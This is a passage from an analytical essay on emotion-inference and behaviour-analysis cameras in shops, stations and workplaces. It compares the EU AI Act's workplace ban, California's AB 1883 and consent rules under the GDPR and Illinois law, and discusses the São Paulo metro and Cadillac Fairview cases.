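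Between 2,000 and 3,000 shops in France have the software, according to Euronews (2026). The French data protection authority, the CNIL, considers this use prohibited unless parliament passes a law specifically allowing it. Nacera Bekhat, a CNIL official, repeated this position in an interview with Baqué (2025). Veesion's chief executive, Thibault David, replies that the product complies with the GDPR and does no biometric analysis.

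The CNIL objects to the continuous analysis of everybody's behaviour across a shop, which doesn't depend on measuring faces. Its objection could therefore stand even if David is right about biometrics.

On 16 February 2026 the lower house of parliament passed the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants d’outils d’analyse* (2026), a bill that would change the law to let shops test the software until the end of 2027. The text before the Sénat would limit the software to detecting predetermined events that suggest a risk of theft, and would require shops to inform the public beforehand. Paul Midy, the member of parliament who proposed the experiment, also tried to add it to the RIPOST law, but a joint committee of the two houses rejected the amendment. In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net described the shop bill as stalled, while shops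 went on installing the cameras.

### How a gesture becomes a suspicion

A shopper moves a hand from a shelf to a coat pocket, and the software sends an alert because this movement often accompanied theft in the clips it was trained on. The software has inferred an intention from a visible movement, possibly without inferring what the shopper felt.

When a shop's cameras flag a shopper's behaviour as suspicious, a guard can act on the alert without knowing the shopper's name. A video clip and an aisle number are enough for the guard to start following someone who may only have been putting away a phone. The US airport programme for spotting suspicious demeanour worked similarly, but used officers instead of cameras.

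Vendors point out that a person makes the final decision. That is a real safeguard, but a guard who receives a clip because the software flagged it as suspicious is not judging it independently. France's national human rights commission warned in June 2024 that people tend to follow a computer's alerts, and feared that they would end up carrying out the machine's decisions instead of checking them.

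A shop's own records can also make the software look better than it is. Suppose 20 people steal something in a week and the software flags ten of them. If the guards follow only flagged shoppers and catch eight thieves, the manager will see that the software flagged every thief who was caught, but not that it missed ten others. The innocent shoppers whom guards followed probably won't appear in the records either, unless they complained.

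### Recognising someone who comes back

A profile accumulates information about a person over time, unlike a single alert, which is soon forgotten. To build a profile, a system has to recognise that the person on camera today is the same person who was on camera last week.

Clothing may be enough to track a person within a single day. Police in the Belgian city of Kortrijk have used software from the company BriefCam since 2019. If somebody with a backpack and a blue coat runs off, officers can search for that description and follow the person from camera to camera. The French evaluation committee raised the similar possibility of matching an abandoned bag to its owner by the colour of the owner's clothes. French law did not allow this during the experiment.

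To recognise a visitor across weeks, the system needs something more stable than clothes, such as a face template, a phone's wireless signal or a loyalty card. It can then give the visitor a number. After six visits, the record for visitor 4471 might show that they come on Fridays, spend a long time near the wine and look irritated in queues. A guard can then watch them more closely, or a screen can show them a particular offer, without anyone knowing who they are. If they pay by card on the seventh visit, the shop may be able to attach a name to the previous six.

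This mechanism is the least well documented of those discussed here. Veesion says its software doesn't analyse faces and therefore can't recognise regular customers, which is plausible for a product that looks for gestures. Directory screens in Canadian shopping centres converted visitors' faces into numerical representations, which could make it possible to recognise returning visitors. But none of the station, street or shop systems described above is known to have kept a record of a visitor's moods from one visit to the next.

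### An advertising screen that learns

An adaptive screen can work without recognising anyone. A hypothetical screen near a station's ticket barriers has a small camera above it and chooses between two advertisements, one for quick coffee and one for a weekend break. The software labels each viewer "tense" or "relaxed" and counts how often people look at the advertisement for at least two seconds. After 400 viewers, its records are as follows.

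| Inferred state | Advertisement | Times shown | Looked for two seconds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Quick coffee | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Tense | Weekend break | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Relaxed | Quick coffee | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Relaxed | Weekend break | 100 | 9 | 9% |

The next person walks up, and the loop begins:

1. The software infers a state. It labels the person "tense".
2. It chooses a message. The weekend break has done better with tense viewers, so the screen shows that. Perhaps one time in ten it shows the other advertisement instead, in case the earlier results were down to luck.
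3. It measures the reaction. The camera records that the person looked at the screen for three seconds, which counts as a success.
4. It updates its choice. The weekend break has now succeeded with 19 of 101 tense viewers, and its rate rises from 18% to 18.8%.

The general rule is new rate = old rate + (result − old rate) / *n*, where the result is 1 if the viewer looks and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of times the screen has shown that advertisement to viewers with that label. If the person had looked away, the rate would have fallen to 17.8%. One viewer hardly changes the rate, but a busy station supplies thousands of viewers a day.

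This software identified tense commuters as a good audience for holidays by counting responses, without anyone programming that rule. If the operator replaced the advertisement for a weekend break with one for an expensive loan, the same method could show that people respond to the loan best when they look worried, and the screen would then show it to them at those moments. This could amount to manipulation in the sense defined earlier, even if nobody at the company had decided to exploit worried people.

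The loop can work even if the emotion labels are wrong, as long as people with the same label tend to react alike. For example, the label "tense" might actually pick out people who are squinting at the departure board. Poor emotion recognition therefore doesn't protect passers-by from this use of it. Whether emotional targeting changes people's choices is a separate empirical question, since people can look at an advertisement without buying anything.

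The software can delete each face after a few seconds and keep only the counts in the table. The operator could then truthfully say that it stores no pictures and knows nobody's name. The CNIL was not persuaded by a similar argument about cameras that estimate customers' ages in tobacco shops. PPC Land's *French data watchdog rejects AI age cameras in tobacco shops* reports that the CNIL believes such cameras pose risks to fundamental rights even when they process images on the spot and store nothing. One of its concerns was that people would come to accept such cameras as normal in public places.

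Advertising screens in the São Paulo metro inferred passengers' emotions until a court intervened. Network Rail sent images of passengers' faces to Amazon with advertising revenue in mind. Neither case establishes that a screen used its viewers' reactions to choose what to show the next person with the same emotion label.

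## The case for prohibition

Some organisations want the law to forbid emotion inference without waiting for proof that an employer or an advertiser has misused emotion scores. The EU's two data protection bodies took this position in June 2021, soon after the European Commission proposed the AI Act: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions.

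In their Joint Opinion 5/2021, the EDPB and EDPS (2021) called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended prohibiting it. Their press release left room for very specific exceptions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's legal analysis, *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, describes as health and research uses. The opinion also recommended banning AI that automatically recognises faces, gait, voices, keystrokes or other behavioural signals in places open to the public, because people expect to be anonymous there. Read literally, this second ban would probably have ruled out the software that checks French shoppers' gestures for signs of theft.

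EPIC wants to ban emotion recognition in all contexts. ARTICLE 19, the freedom-of-expression group, has called for a ban on designing, developing, selling and using it. California's unions asked only for limits on employers, but they make many of the same arguments.

### Why consent and safeguards are not enough for them

EPIC's case starts with the unequal power between employers and workers. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and EPIC argues that people can't give it freely when they feel they must reveal information to keep their jobs. Workers may have to use company equipment at home or install an employer's software on their own phones, and many don't know that the software infers emotions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the same point in a bill analysis, writing that privacy "should not be a commodity that one is required to exchange"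 for a job.

EPIC also says that over half of large US employers had adopted emotion recognition by 2023. That is hard to believe, since Gartner's figure for monitoring of any kind is only a little higher.

Because employers have more power than employees, an employee's signature isn't enough to make emotion inference acceptable. But unequal power doesn't by itself make the practice wrong, since employees also have little say over uniforms or opening hours. Supporters of a ban need a further claim about feelings in particular to justify it.

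Oakland Privacy, a group that supported the California bill, wrote in a letter to the committee that our silent thoughts and our feelings on a given day are "literally what privacy is made of". A call centre pays its agents to be polite, and a supervisor can check that by listening to a call. On this view, paying agents doesn't also give the employer the right to know whether they are sad.

The claim holds whether or not the software is accurate. A correct "sad" label may reveal to a manager a depression that the employee wanted to keep private, and an employee may have to disclose a medical condition to correct a wrong one. EPIC describes systems that alert supervisors to a worker's apparent distress, and a few that recommend a diagnosis. It also says that security software that claims to detect guilt threatens the right against self-incrimination, because it treats a suspect's bodily signals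 as a confession.

One objection to prohibition is that people infer each other's moods all day, and some would like help with it. The European Commission suggests that emotion recognition could help autistic employees understand their colleagues. EPIC opposes any exception for medical or safety uses, and argues that less intrusive methods are available. For drowsy drivers, it recommends limits on driving hours and sensors that detect swerving. These are good alternatives for drivers, but they don't help an autistic employee who wants to know whether a colleague is annoyed. However, software that did help would reveal the colleague's mood, which the colleague might not want.

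Supporters of a ban also worry that safeguards would make a weak inference look credible. A certified, well-documented system seems to measure something real, and an employee who disputes its score has to challenge the certification too. EDRi's *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* makes a similar argument about predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance, which it says give discrimination "a false objectivity" and make it harder to contest. EPIC fears that an employer could dismiss staff who are organising a union and cite their "dissatisfaction" scores as the reason.

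I find this argument weaker than the one about inner life.

The case for prohibition depends on machine inferences about emotion and body language being so unreliable that no test could sort good systems from bad ones. Whether they are that unreliable is a scientific question. Serious accuracy tests might also expose bad products, and a standard that no product could meet would work much like a ban.

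### What the EU prohibits

The EU adopted a much narrower ban than its data protection bodies wanted. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, in the Act's preamble, cites the doubtful science and the weak position of workers and students. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, a practice falls under the ban only if it meets four conditions.

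The ban covers putting a system on the market, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it, so it applies to the provider who sells a system as well as the employer who uses it. FPF finds it unclear whether the ban covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. An employer who switches that function on for staff meetings seems to be using AI to infer emotions. It is less certain whether the ban applies to the provider, whose product is mainly a transcriber.

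To fall under the ban, a system must also infer emotions from biometric data. The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. Under its reading of "biometric", the ban covers software that infers a mood from the rhythm of someone's typing, but not software that infers it from what they write.

The third condition is that the system operates in a workplace or an educational institution. According to the Commission, a workplace can be an office, a shop, a stadium, a car or a video call. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees.

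Finally, the system must not be for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly:

- A therapeutic use requires a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that the manufacturer declares it meets EU requirements.
- Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't qualify.
- The use must be strictly necessary, and the employer must consider less intrusive methods.
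- The employer can't reuse the data for anything else.

General stress monitoring and software intended to detect burnout or depression at work both fail this test. Even an employer who bought such software with kind motives would learn about the mental health of staff.

The Commission's examples show where it draws the line.

| Prohibited | Outside the ban |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its agents' anger | A call centre tracks its customers' anger, for example to help agents cope |
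| A supermarket tracks whether its employees are happy | A supermarket looks for customers who are about to commit a robbery, with safeguards and without tracking employees |
| An employer measures boredom or anxiety among staff in general | An employer measures them in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals |
| A company scores emotions during recruitment or probation | An employee trains with emotion recognition, and the results never reach HR or affect the job |
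| A school requires pupils to use a language app that infers emotions | Somebody uses the same app independently |

The training example is surprising because Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training. The Commission presumably thinks the practice is harmless if the results have no effect on the employment relationship. The call-centre software that reportedly told supervisors which agents got the most prompts would not meet that condition.

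A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### What the EU ban leaves out

Most of the public places in the previous section fall outside the ban because passengers and shoppers are not at work. The Commission mentions "intelligent billboards" that use emotion recognition for advertising. A billboard could still be illegal under the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, but only if it met their separate conditions, including a likelihood of significant harm. Otherwise, emotion recognition outside work and education is allowed but counts as high-risk, which brings additional duties.

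Crowds are a difficult case. A system that counts angry faces in a stadium infers individuals' emotions, unlike one that measures the general noise and mood. The spectators are not at work, but the camera also captures the stewards, who are. The Commission accepts that a deployer can't completely avoid this, and treats the system as outside the ban if its main purpose is not to assess staff. The deployer must still use safeguards and ensure that employees don't suffer as a result. This approach is reasonable for a steward who occasionally walks through the frame, but less so for a cashier who stands in front of a "customer" camera for eight hours.

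It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes both emotions and intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too, for consistency with the definition, and the Dutch data protection authority agrees. FPF doubts this interpretation because neither the article nor Recital 44 mentions intentions. Its example is software that predicts from an employee's face on video calls that they are about to resign. If FPF is right, a provider could sell a "resignation risk" score, but it would have to show that the software didn't infer unhappiness as an intermediate step.

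The guidelines don't bind anyone. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

### Two definitions of biometric data

The GDPR's requirement that biometric data allow unique identification, which the AI Act lacks, could decide how much of the ban survives.

Emotion inference often doesn't need data distinctive enough to identify someone. A call centre's software might keep only an agent's pitch, volume and speaking rate, stored under the agent's staff number. These measurements fit the AI Act's definition of biometric data, but they may not fit the GDPR's, because thousands of people could produce the same three numbers. If the GDPR's definition governed the ban on emotion inference at work, this software could fall outside it.

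The Commission says in a footnote that each definition applies in its own field, so the broader one governs the ban. FPF objects that the Commission seems to have ignored Recital 14 of the AI Act, which says that the term "biometric data" should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's concept.

The Commission has the better argument. The lawmakers left the identification requirement out of the article, and a recital can help interpret an article but can't add a condition to it. The other reading would also perversely free a provider from the ban for discarding the details that identify a speaker, which is normally a way to protect privacy.

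The narrower definition does apply under the GDPR itself, so emotion data that can't identify anyone may miss the extra protection for special-category data, sensitive data that the GDPR forbids processing without a specific exception. In a 2022 case about a bank's voice analysis, the Hungarian data protection authority treated the data from the recordings as ordinary personal data but still ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

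### How California's bill shrank

California's law began as a much broader bill. Assembly member Isaac Bryan introduced AB 1883 in February 2026, after a similar bill failed the year before. The first version would have banned workplace surveillance tools that recognised emotions or gait, or collected neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). It would also have banned facial recognition, except for unlocking devices and secure areas. Employers could not have used surveillance tools to infer a worker's religion, disability or other protected status, or to identify workers engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising a union.

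The bill's legislative record shows how amendments removed most of this:

- On 13 April, the bill moved from banning most of these technologies to banning particular uses of them. It also gained a clause that allowed safety tools, as long as their AI didn't infer emotions or use gait or neural data.
- On 18 May, it limited the facial recognition ban to inferences used for dismissal or discipline, and added an exemption for defence and aerospace work.
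- On 2 July, it lost the provisions on gait, facial recognition, protected status and protected activity.
- On 13 August, it lost its protection for independent contractors and the right of workers to sue under it.
- On 21 August, a ban on AI tools "capable of" inferring emotions became a ban on using them "for" that purpose.

The governor signed the bill on 30 September. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that AB 1883 and three other bills showed how to "put guardrails on AI at work" (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026).

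Some descriptions of the law are out of date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a law firm's summary from before the signing, says the bill also restricts "other specified forms of workplace monitoring", but the final text doesn't. Even a Senate analysis from 24 August quotes supporters who describe the deleted rules on gait and facial recognition.

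### What AB 1883 now prohibits

As enacted, AB 1883 prohibits public and private employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data.

The bill is broader than the EU ban in one respect. Its first version tied emotion recognition to biometric data and physical state, but the final version drops that limit and counts tools that collect communications as surveillance tools. It therefore seems to cover software that infers an employee's mood from Slack messages, which the EU ban does not. The bill is also narrower in that it protects only current employees, so a company could probably still score the emotions of job applicants.

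The earlier wording, "capable of", might have banned an ordinary meeting transcriber, because many general-purpose models can label a speaker's emotion. The final wording, "for", avoids that, but an investigator now has to show what the employer used the tool for.

The safety clause has also changed, and now says that the section doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions for safety reasons. A union could reply that the final condition applies to safety tools too. The employer's reading fits the words "or otherwise" better, and the bill's history supports it, because the legislature deleted the words that kept emotion inference out of the safety clause.

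For example, the April version would have prohibited employers from using SmartCap, a headband that measures brainwaves to detect fatigue, even for safety. Under the enacted law, a mining company could argue that the safety clause permits the headband. The law does not define safety or require the employer to look for a less intrusive method.

A separate exemption covers aircraft development and national security, military, space and defence work, but only if an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

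The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. The law has no rule for counting violations. For an employer that scored 1,700 call-centre agents, the maximum would be $850,000 if each agent counted as one violation, and far higher if each call did. A court can also order the employer to stop, and award punitive damages and legal fees.

The state's Labor Commissioner may enforce the law but doesn't have to. Public prosecutors may also enforce it, although their general power to enforce the Labor Code expires at the start of 2029 unless the legislature extends it. The legislature removed the workers' right to sue from the bill, but a separate California law lets employees seek civil penalties on the state's behalf for Labor Code violations, so they may still be able to sue.

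AB 1883 sets no start date. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, which here is 1 January 2027.

### Would the ban have covered key fobs?

Counties and businesses objected that the California bill would prohibit routine tools. Its definition of a "workplace surveillance tool" covers almost any device that collects data about employees without a person watching them directly. Local governments said the definition included security cameras, key fobs, ID badges, GPS trackers, Teams and Slack.

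The definition caused problems when combined with the rule on protected activity, although it banned nothing by itself. A camera over a car park will record any picket line there, and business groups pointed out that it can't turn itself off during a strike. They also worried about staff surveys in which employees volunteer their religion or veteran status, because the database that stores the answers might count as a surveillance tool.

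These criticisms of the early text were fair, but they were much weaker against the ban on emotion inference, because key fobs don't infer emotion. The business groups did defend some tools that might, including software that flags inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Oakland Privacy replied that employers could achieve the same ends by other methods.

The Assembly privacy committee thought in April that the amendments made by then had dealt with many of the concerns about routine tools. It rejected the local governments' remark that some of the technologies "conjure images from science fiction", because companies were already selling them. Later amendments removed the rules on protected activity and protected status, which solved the problems with cameras and surveys.

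But the legislature removed more than it needed to in order to answer the overbreadth objection. It could have allowed ordinary cameras and still prohibited employers from inferring a worker's health from their gait or using AI to estimate who might join a union. A narrow exception could have covered the one use of gait analysis that businesses had defended, which was planning the layout of a warehouse.

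Opponents didn't get everything they wanted. The law still applies to public employers, although local governments argued that public employees already have bargaining rights and legal protection against unfair dismissal. Cities and counties can still give employees stronger protection, even though businesses wanted a single statewide rule. Many of these groups were still officially listed as opponents after the last amendments.

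### The two laws compared

| | EU, Article 5(1)(f) | California, AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027, by the default rule |
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers | Employers, including public ones |
| Who is protected | Workers of all kinds, job applicants, pupils and students | Employees |
| Customers and passers-by | Not covered | Not covered |
| What the ban covers | Emotions, and intentions according to the Commission | Emotional state, and collection of neural data |
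| Emotion inferred from text | Not covered | Apparently covered |
| Fatigue | Not an emotion | Not mentioned |
| Safety | Narrow exception for life and health | Broadly worded clause, with no definition of safety |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | $500 for each violation, plus possible punitive damages |
| Stricter rules elsewhere | Member states may protect workers further | Cities and counties may protect employees further |

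In the phone shop from the earlier example, the software labelled the clerk "sad" and the customer "angry". The EU ban covers the clerk's label but not the customer's, and so will California's from January. If the shop said it monitored the clerk's emotions to prevent violent confrontations, the Commission's guidelines would require it to show that this was strictly necessary to protect life or health. A Californian shop could point to the safety clause, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

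## The case for notice and consent, and whether people can refuse

A ban on emotion inference also affects people who would like to use it. Someone who dreads giving presentations might want software to point out when they start to rush or their voice goes flat, and might prefer to hear it from a program than from a colleague. Nierula and colleagues, who recorded faces behind virtual-reality headsets, write that people are often unaware of their own facial expressions, and suggest automatic feedback for training in jobs that depend on good communication, such as healthcare and policing. Their experiment tested whether software could tell expressions apart, not whether trainees want the feedback, though some plausibly would.

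Supporters of individual choice argue that no single rule suits everyone, since one employee may find a stress score useful and another may find it unbearable. Adults already decide for themselves about surgery, drug trials and psychotherapy, which can do more harm or reveal more than a mood label. Supporters of consent can also use the best argument for prohibition, that people's feelings belong to them, to argue that people should decide whether to share those feelings.

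Neither the EU nor California stops a person from buying software that infers emotion and body language, using it alone and keeping the results. The dispute is about systems that somebody else runs. Consent to those systems shows what a person wants only if that person could have refused.

### What counts as consent under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain these requirements, mostly with examples from ordinary commerce.

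Consent is free only if people can refuse or withdraw it without detriment, meaning any real cost or disadvantage. In one example, a lifestyle app asks for access to a phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and then works less well for a user who withdraws consent. Because of this detriment, the consent was never valid and the company must delete the data. In another example, a fashion retailer uses customers' shopping preferences to personalise their discounts. Customers who withdraw consent get the general discounts again, which the EDPB accepts because they lose only an extra benefit. A company that makes consent a condition of its offer can't defend this by pointing out that a competitor has a better one.

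Specific consent means agreeing to each purpose separately. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) calls this a safeguard against function creep, in which data collected for one purpose is gradually used for others. A caller who agrees to a recording "for training purposes" has not agreed to an emotion score computed from it.

For consent to be informed, people need to know at least who wants the data, what kind of data it is, what it is for and that they can withdraw consent later. The company can't hide this information in its general terms and conditions. Consent must also be indicated unambiguously. Silence and inaction don't meet that test, so walking past a camera does not count as consent.

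The company has to prove that it met the tests for valid consent. Even valid consent doesn't justify collecting data that is unnecessary for the purpose. It also doesn't lift the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, which has no exception for employees who consent.

A company may not need to ask for consent, because consent is only one of six legal grounds in the GDPR. Businesses with cameras are most likely to rely on "legitimate interest". EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026), a short guide for organisations, sets out three conditions for using this ground. The interest must be real and lawful, no less intrusive method must be available, and the rights of the people on camera must not outweigh it. A shop that meets these conditions can film its customers without asking them, and they can object only once filming has begun. Legitimate interest is not enough for special-category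 data, for which the company will often need explicit consent.

### The duty to tell people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the AI Act has required deployers to tell people when they are exposed to an emotion recognition system. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published two weeks earlier, explain how to do this.

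The deployer must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children. The duty covers analysis of both live footage and recordings. It applies even if the deployer can't identify anyone, so a shop can't avoid it by deleting faces after a few seconds.

People must get the information by the time they are first exposed to the system. Each new person must be given notice, since a customer who arrives at noon has not seen what the shop told customers at nine. This is harder with recordings, because if a call centre decides in December to analyse its calls from June, a notice comes too late to help callers decide whether to stay on the line.

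The Act doesn't prescribe a form for the notice, and the Commission accepts text, standard icons, speech or a combination, depending on the place and the people. Its examples are a pop-up before a computer game that records the player's emotions, and a visible notice at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age. The notice must be easy to see or hear, easy to understand and distinct from its surroundings. A line in a manual, a menu or a set of terms that people rarely read is not enough.

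Under Article 50(3), deployers have to disclose only that the system is operating, not why. Data protection law separately requires them to state the purpose, and the Commission suggests that they could combine the two notices.

An exception covers systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards. The Commission reads this exception more loosely than the similar ones for chatbots and deepfakes. Those require a law that explicitly authorises secret use, whereas for emotion recognition it is enough that the general rules on police powers permit the use. A police camera could therefore label a passer-by "aggressive" without that person ever finding out.

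Deployers who break the rule face fines that work as they do under the workplace ban, but with a lower maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority.

People can be told about a system without having consented to it. The Commission states that informing people does not by itself make the use of a system lawful, and Article 50(3) gives nobody a right to refuse. If the phone shop from the earlier example puts up a sign reading "Emotion recognition in operation", a customer who needs a wrong bill corrected may dislike the sign but still have to stand at the desk.

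### Two Illinois laws

Illinois has required consent for some biometric data since 2008. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to tell people in writing that they are collecting such data, why and for how long, and to get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation, or $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. After the state's supreme court decided in 2023 that every scan could count as a violation, the legislature limited each person to a single award.

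Illinois's biometric privacy law lists fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, but not emotions. In 2024 a US federal appeals court ruled, in a case against Meta, that the law doesn't cover face measurements that can't identify anyone. The same reasoning might exclude emotion software that keeps only a speaker's pitch and pace. That data might also fall outside the GDPR's definition of biometric data.

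The Illinois law also gives employees weak protection. It defines a written release at work as one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so an employer can refuse to employ anyone who doesn't sign. Under the GDPR, that condition would make the consent invalid.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has applied since 2020. An employer that wants AI to analyse an applicant's recorded interview must say so beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and obtain consent. The employer can't use AI to evaluate an applicant who refuses. But the law doesn't require the employer to offer another kind of interview, so refusing may cost the applicant the chance to be considered. The act sets no penalty for employers that break it.

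| Rule | What the organisation must do | What happens if a person says no |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the organisation relies on consent | Inform people and get an active yes for each purpose | It can't go ahead on that ground, and the person must not suffer for it |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(3) | Tell people that the system is operating | Nothing: the rule doesn't ask for an answer |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Give written notice and get a written release | It can't collect the data, but an employer may withhold the job |
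| Illinois video-interview law | Give notice, explain the AI and get consent | It can't use the AI, but needn't offer another interview |

### Refusing an employer

European regulators have shared EPIC's doubts about employees' consent for years. The Article 29 Working Party, which preceded the EDPB, concluded in its *Opinion on data processing at work* that employees can seldom freely give, refuse or withdraw consent because they depend on the employer. It told employers to find another legal ground in all but exceptional cases, and to check whether the monitoring was proportionate whatever ground they chose.

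The EDPB repeats this reasoning and applies it to job applicants too. An employee asked to switch on camera monitoring will probably feel pressure to agree, even if nobody makes a threat, because they fear the consequences of refusing. Even if a manager sincerely says the choice is free, the employee can't be certain that refusing won't hurt their chances of promotion.

The EDPB allows consent at work only if giving or refusing it makes no difference at all to the employee. Its example is a film crew that needs to shoot in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background, and gives those who object equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends.

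That works because filming is short, has nothing to do with anyone's performance and gives the employer no reason to care who moved. Emotion inference in a call centre has none of these features. Outside the EU, where such a system may be legal, a comparable alternative would have to give agents who refused the same kinds of call, pay, targets and access to bonuses, and let agents withdraw in the middle of a shift. The employer would also have to keep supervisors from having a list of who had refused, which is difficult if they receive reports on everyone else.

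An agent who refuses will not get the on-screen prompts and might miss some useful advice. That alone is like losing one of the retailer's personalised discounts. But if the prompts raise customer-satisfaction scores and those scores determine bonuses, agents who refuse lose money, and those who agree are no longer consenting freely either.

The employer would also find it hard to prove that nobody suffered for refusing. If two of 40 agents refuse and neither gets a promotion that year, it could be a coincidence or a punishment, and two people are too few for statistics to show which. Under the GDPR the employer has the burden of proof, so the doubt counts against the employer.

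The rule limits only what an employer can justify with an employee's signed consent, so it is less paternalistic than it can look. An employer could still pay for speech-coaching software that runs on the employee's own device and sends the employer no scores or list of users. That would remove most of the objections to consent at work, but also most of the reasons an employer might have for wanting the scores.

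### Everyone in the frame

In public places, consent is difficult to obtain more because of the number of people involved than because of unequal power. The EDPB considers consent a suitable basis for video surveillance only in exceptional cases, because a camera usually films many people and all of them have to agree.

A station can't rely on getting everyone's consent to emotion inference, even if almost nobody objects. If each person agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* people in view agree is *p*ⁿ. If 99% of people accepted emotion inference, the chance that 100 passers-by would all accept it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 passers-by, it would be about 0.004%.

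The two best-documented cases never reached this problem, since neither company asked anyone.

### Advertising panels in the São Paulo metro

In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private operator of Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed advertising panels with cameras at seven stations. Access Now, a digital-rights group that submitted an expert opinion to the court, says the panels used a system from the analytics company AdMobilize to detect viewers' faces and infer their emotion, gender and age.

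The consumer institute Idec sued, and a court quickly ordered ViaQuatro to switch the cameras off within 48 hours or pay R$50,000 a day. The court later told it to cover them with stickers. Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição of a São Paulo civil court issued the final ruling at first instance in May 2021 (São Paulo Court of Appeals, 2021).

ViaQuatro argued that the system produced only statistics, counting people, measuring how long they looked and estimating their gender, age group and emotions, and that it stored no images and could not identify anyone. The judge found that the company had not proved this. It had never asked for an expert examination of the cameras in the stations. Instead, it offered a report from another lawsuit, in which an expert had examined identical equipment elsewhere. The judge refused to admit the report because Idec had taken no part in that case.

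The judge also decided that the defence would have failed even if it were true. Nobody disputed that ViaQuatro used passengers' images for commercial purposes without telling them. Brazil's data protection law allows the use of sensitive data, including biometric data, only with specific consent or on a few other grounds, and none of those applied. It seemed to the judge that detecting a face involved biometric data even without identifying the person. She relied partly on a Brazilian decree that defines biometric data as measurable biological and behavioural features that can be used for automated recognition, such as face shape, voice and gait.

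She contrasted the panels with security cameras, which she thought a metro operator could and should have. She also adopted the public prosecutors' argument that the worst abuse was making the survey compulsory. Passengers can walk past a market researcher, but they had to pass ViaQuatro's panels to catch a train, and the panels used their facial reactions to the advertisements as survey answers.

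The ruling allows ViaQuatro to resume using the technology if it first gives passengers clear, specific information and gets their consent, using what the judge called "the relevant tools". She did not say what those tools might be. A button on the panel that starts a short survey would probably be enough, though few commuters would press it.

The order covered only data collection, so the screens could keep showing advertisements throughout, and ViaQuatro could sell the space without data on viewers' emotions.

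Idec had asked for R$100 million in collective damages, and the judge awarded R$100,000. In May 2023 an appeal court raised this to R$500,000, payable to a public fund, according to Idec (2023), which noted that the company could still appeal. Access Now says the first ruling protected around 350,000 passers-by, so the higher sum comes to about R$1.40 each. An operator could treat that as a business expense, so the order to stop mattered more than the damages.

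### Shopping-centre maps in Canada

Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest owners of shopping centres, put cameras in touchscreen maps at its Canadian properties. The software estimated shoppers' age and gender. It did not infer emotions, but a company could add that feature by changing the model, without new hardware.

Shoppers discovered face-analysis software by accident in July 2018, when somebody at a Calgary shopping centre photographed a map screen displaying code with names like "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer" and posted the picture on Reddit. The privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia investigated, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) gives their findings.

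The software ran at 12 centres for two months in 2018, after a test the year before. When a face came into view, it captured an image for a few milliseconds, converted it into a numerical representation and estimated the probability of each of eight age groups. For one shopper it gave 54% for 38 to 43 and 33% for 48 to 53. (There was no group in between, so it could not have classified a 45-year-old correctly.)

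Cadillac Fairview called this "anonymous video analytics" and told the investigators that it kept only the age and gender estimates. The investigators obtained the supplier's database and found 5,061,324 numerical representations of faces, along with times and locations. The supplier could not explain why it had collected the identifiers that went with them, because the programmer responsible had left. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had used the data to identify shoppers.

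News reports, including Warburton (2020) for Reuters, often described the five million representations as five million people. The commissioners say that the representations came from an unknown number of individuals. Someone who consulted a map three times could account for three of them.

The company argued that it wasn't collecting personal information, and that its privacy policy would cover any consent it needed. The commissioners took this apart in some detail:

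- Stickers on the entrance doors said that the centre recorded video "for your safety and security". They didn't mention demographic analysis.
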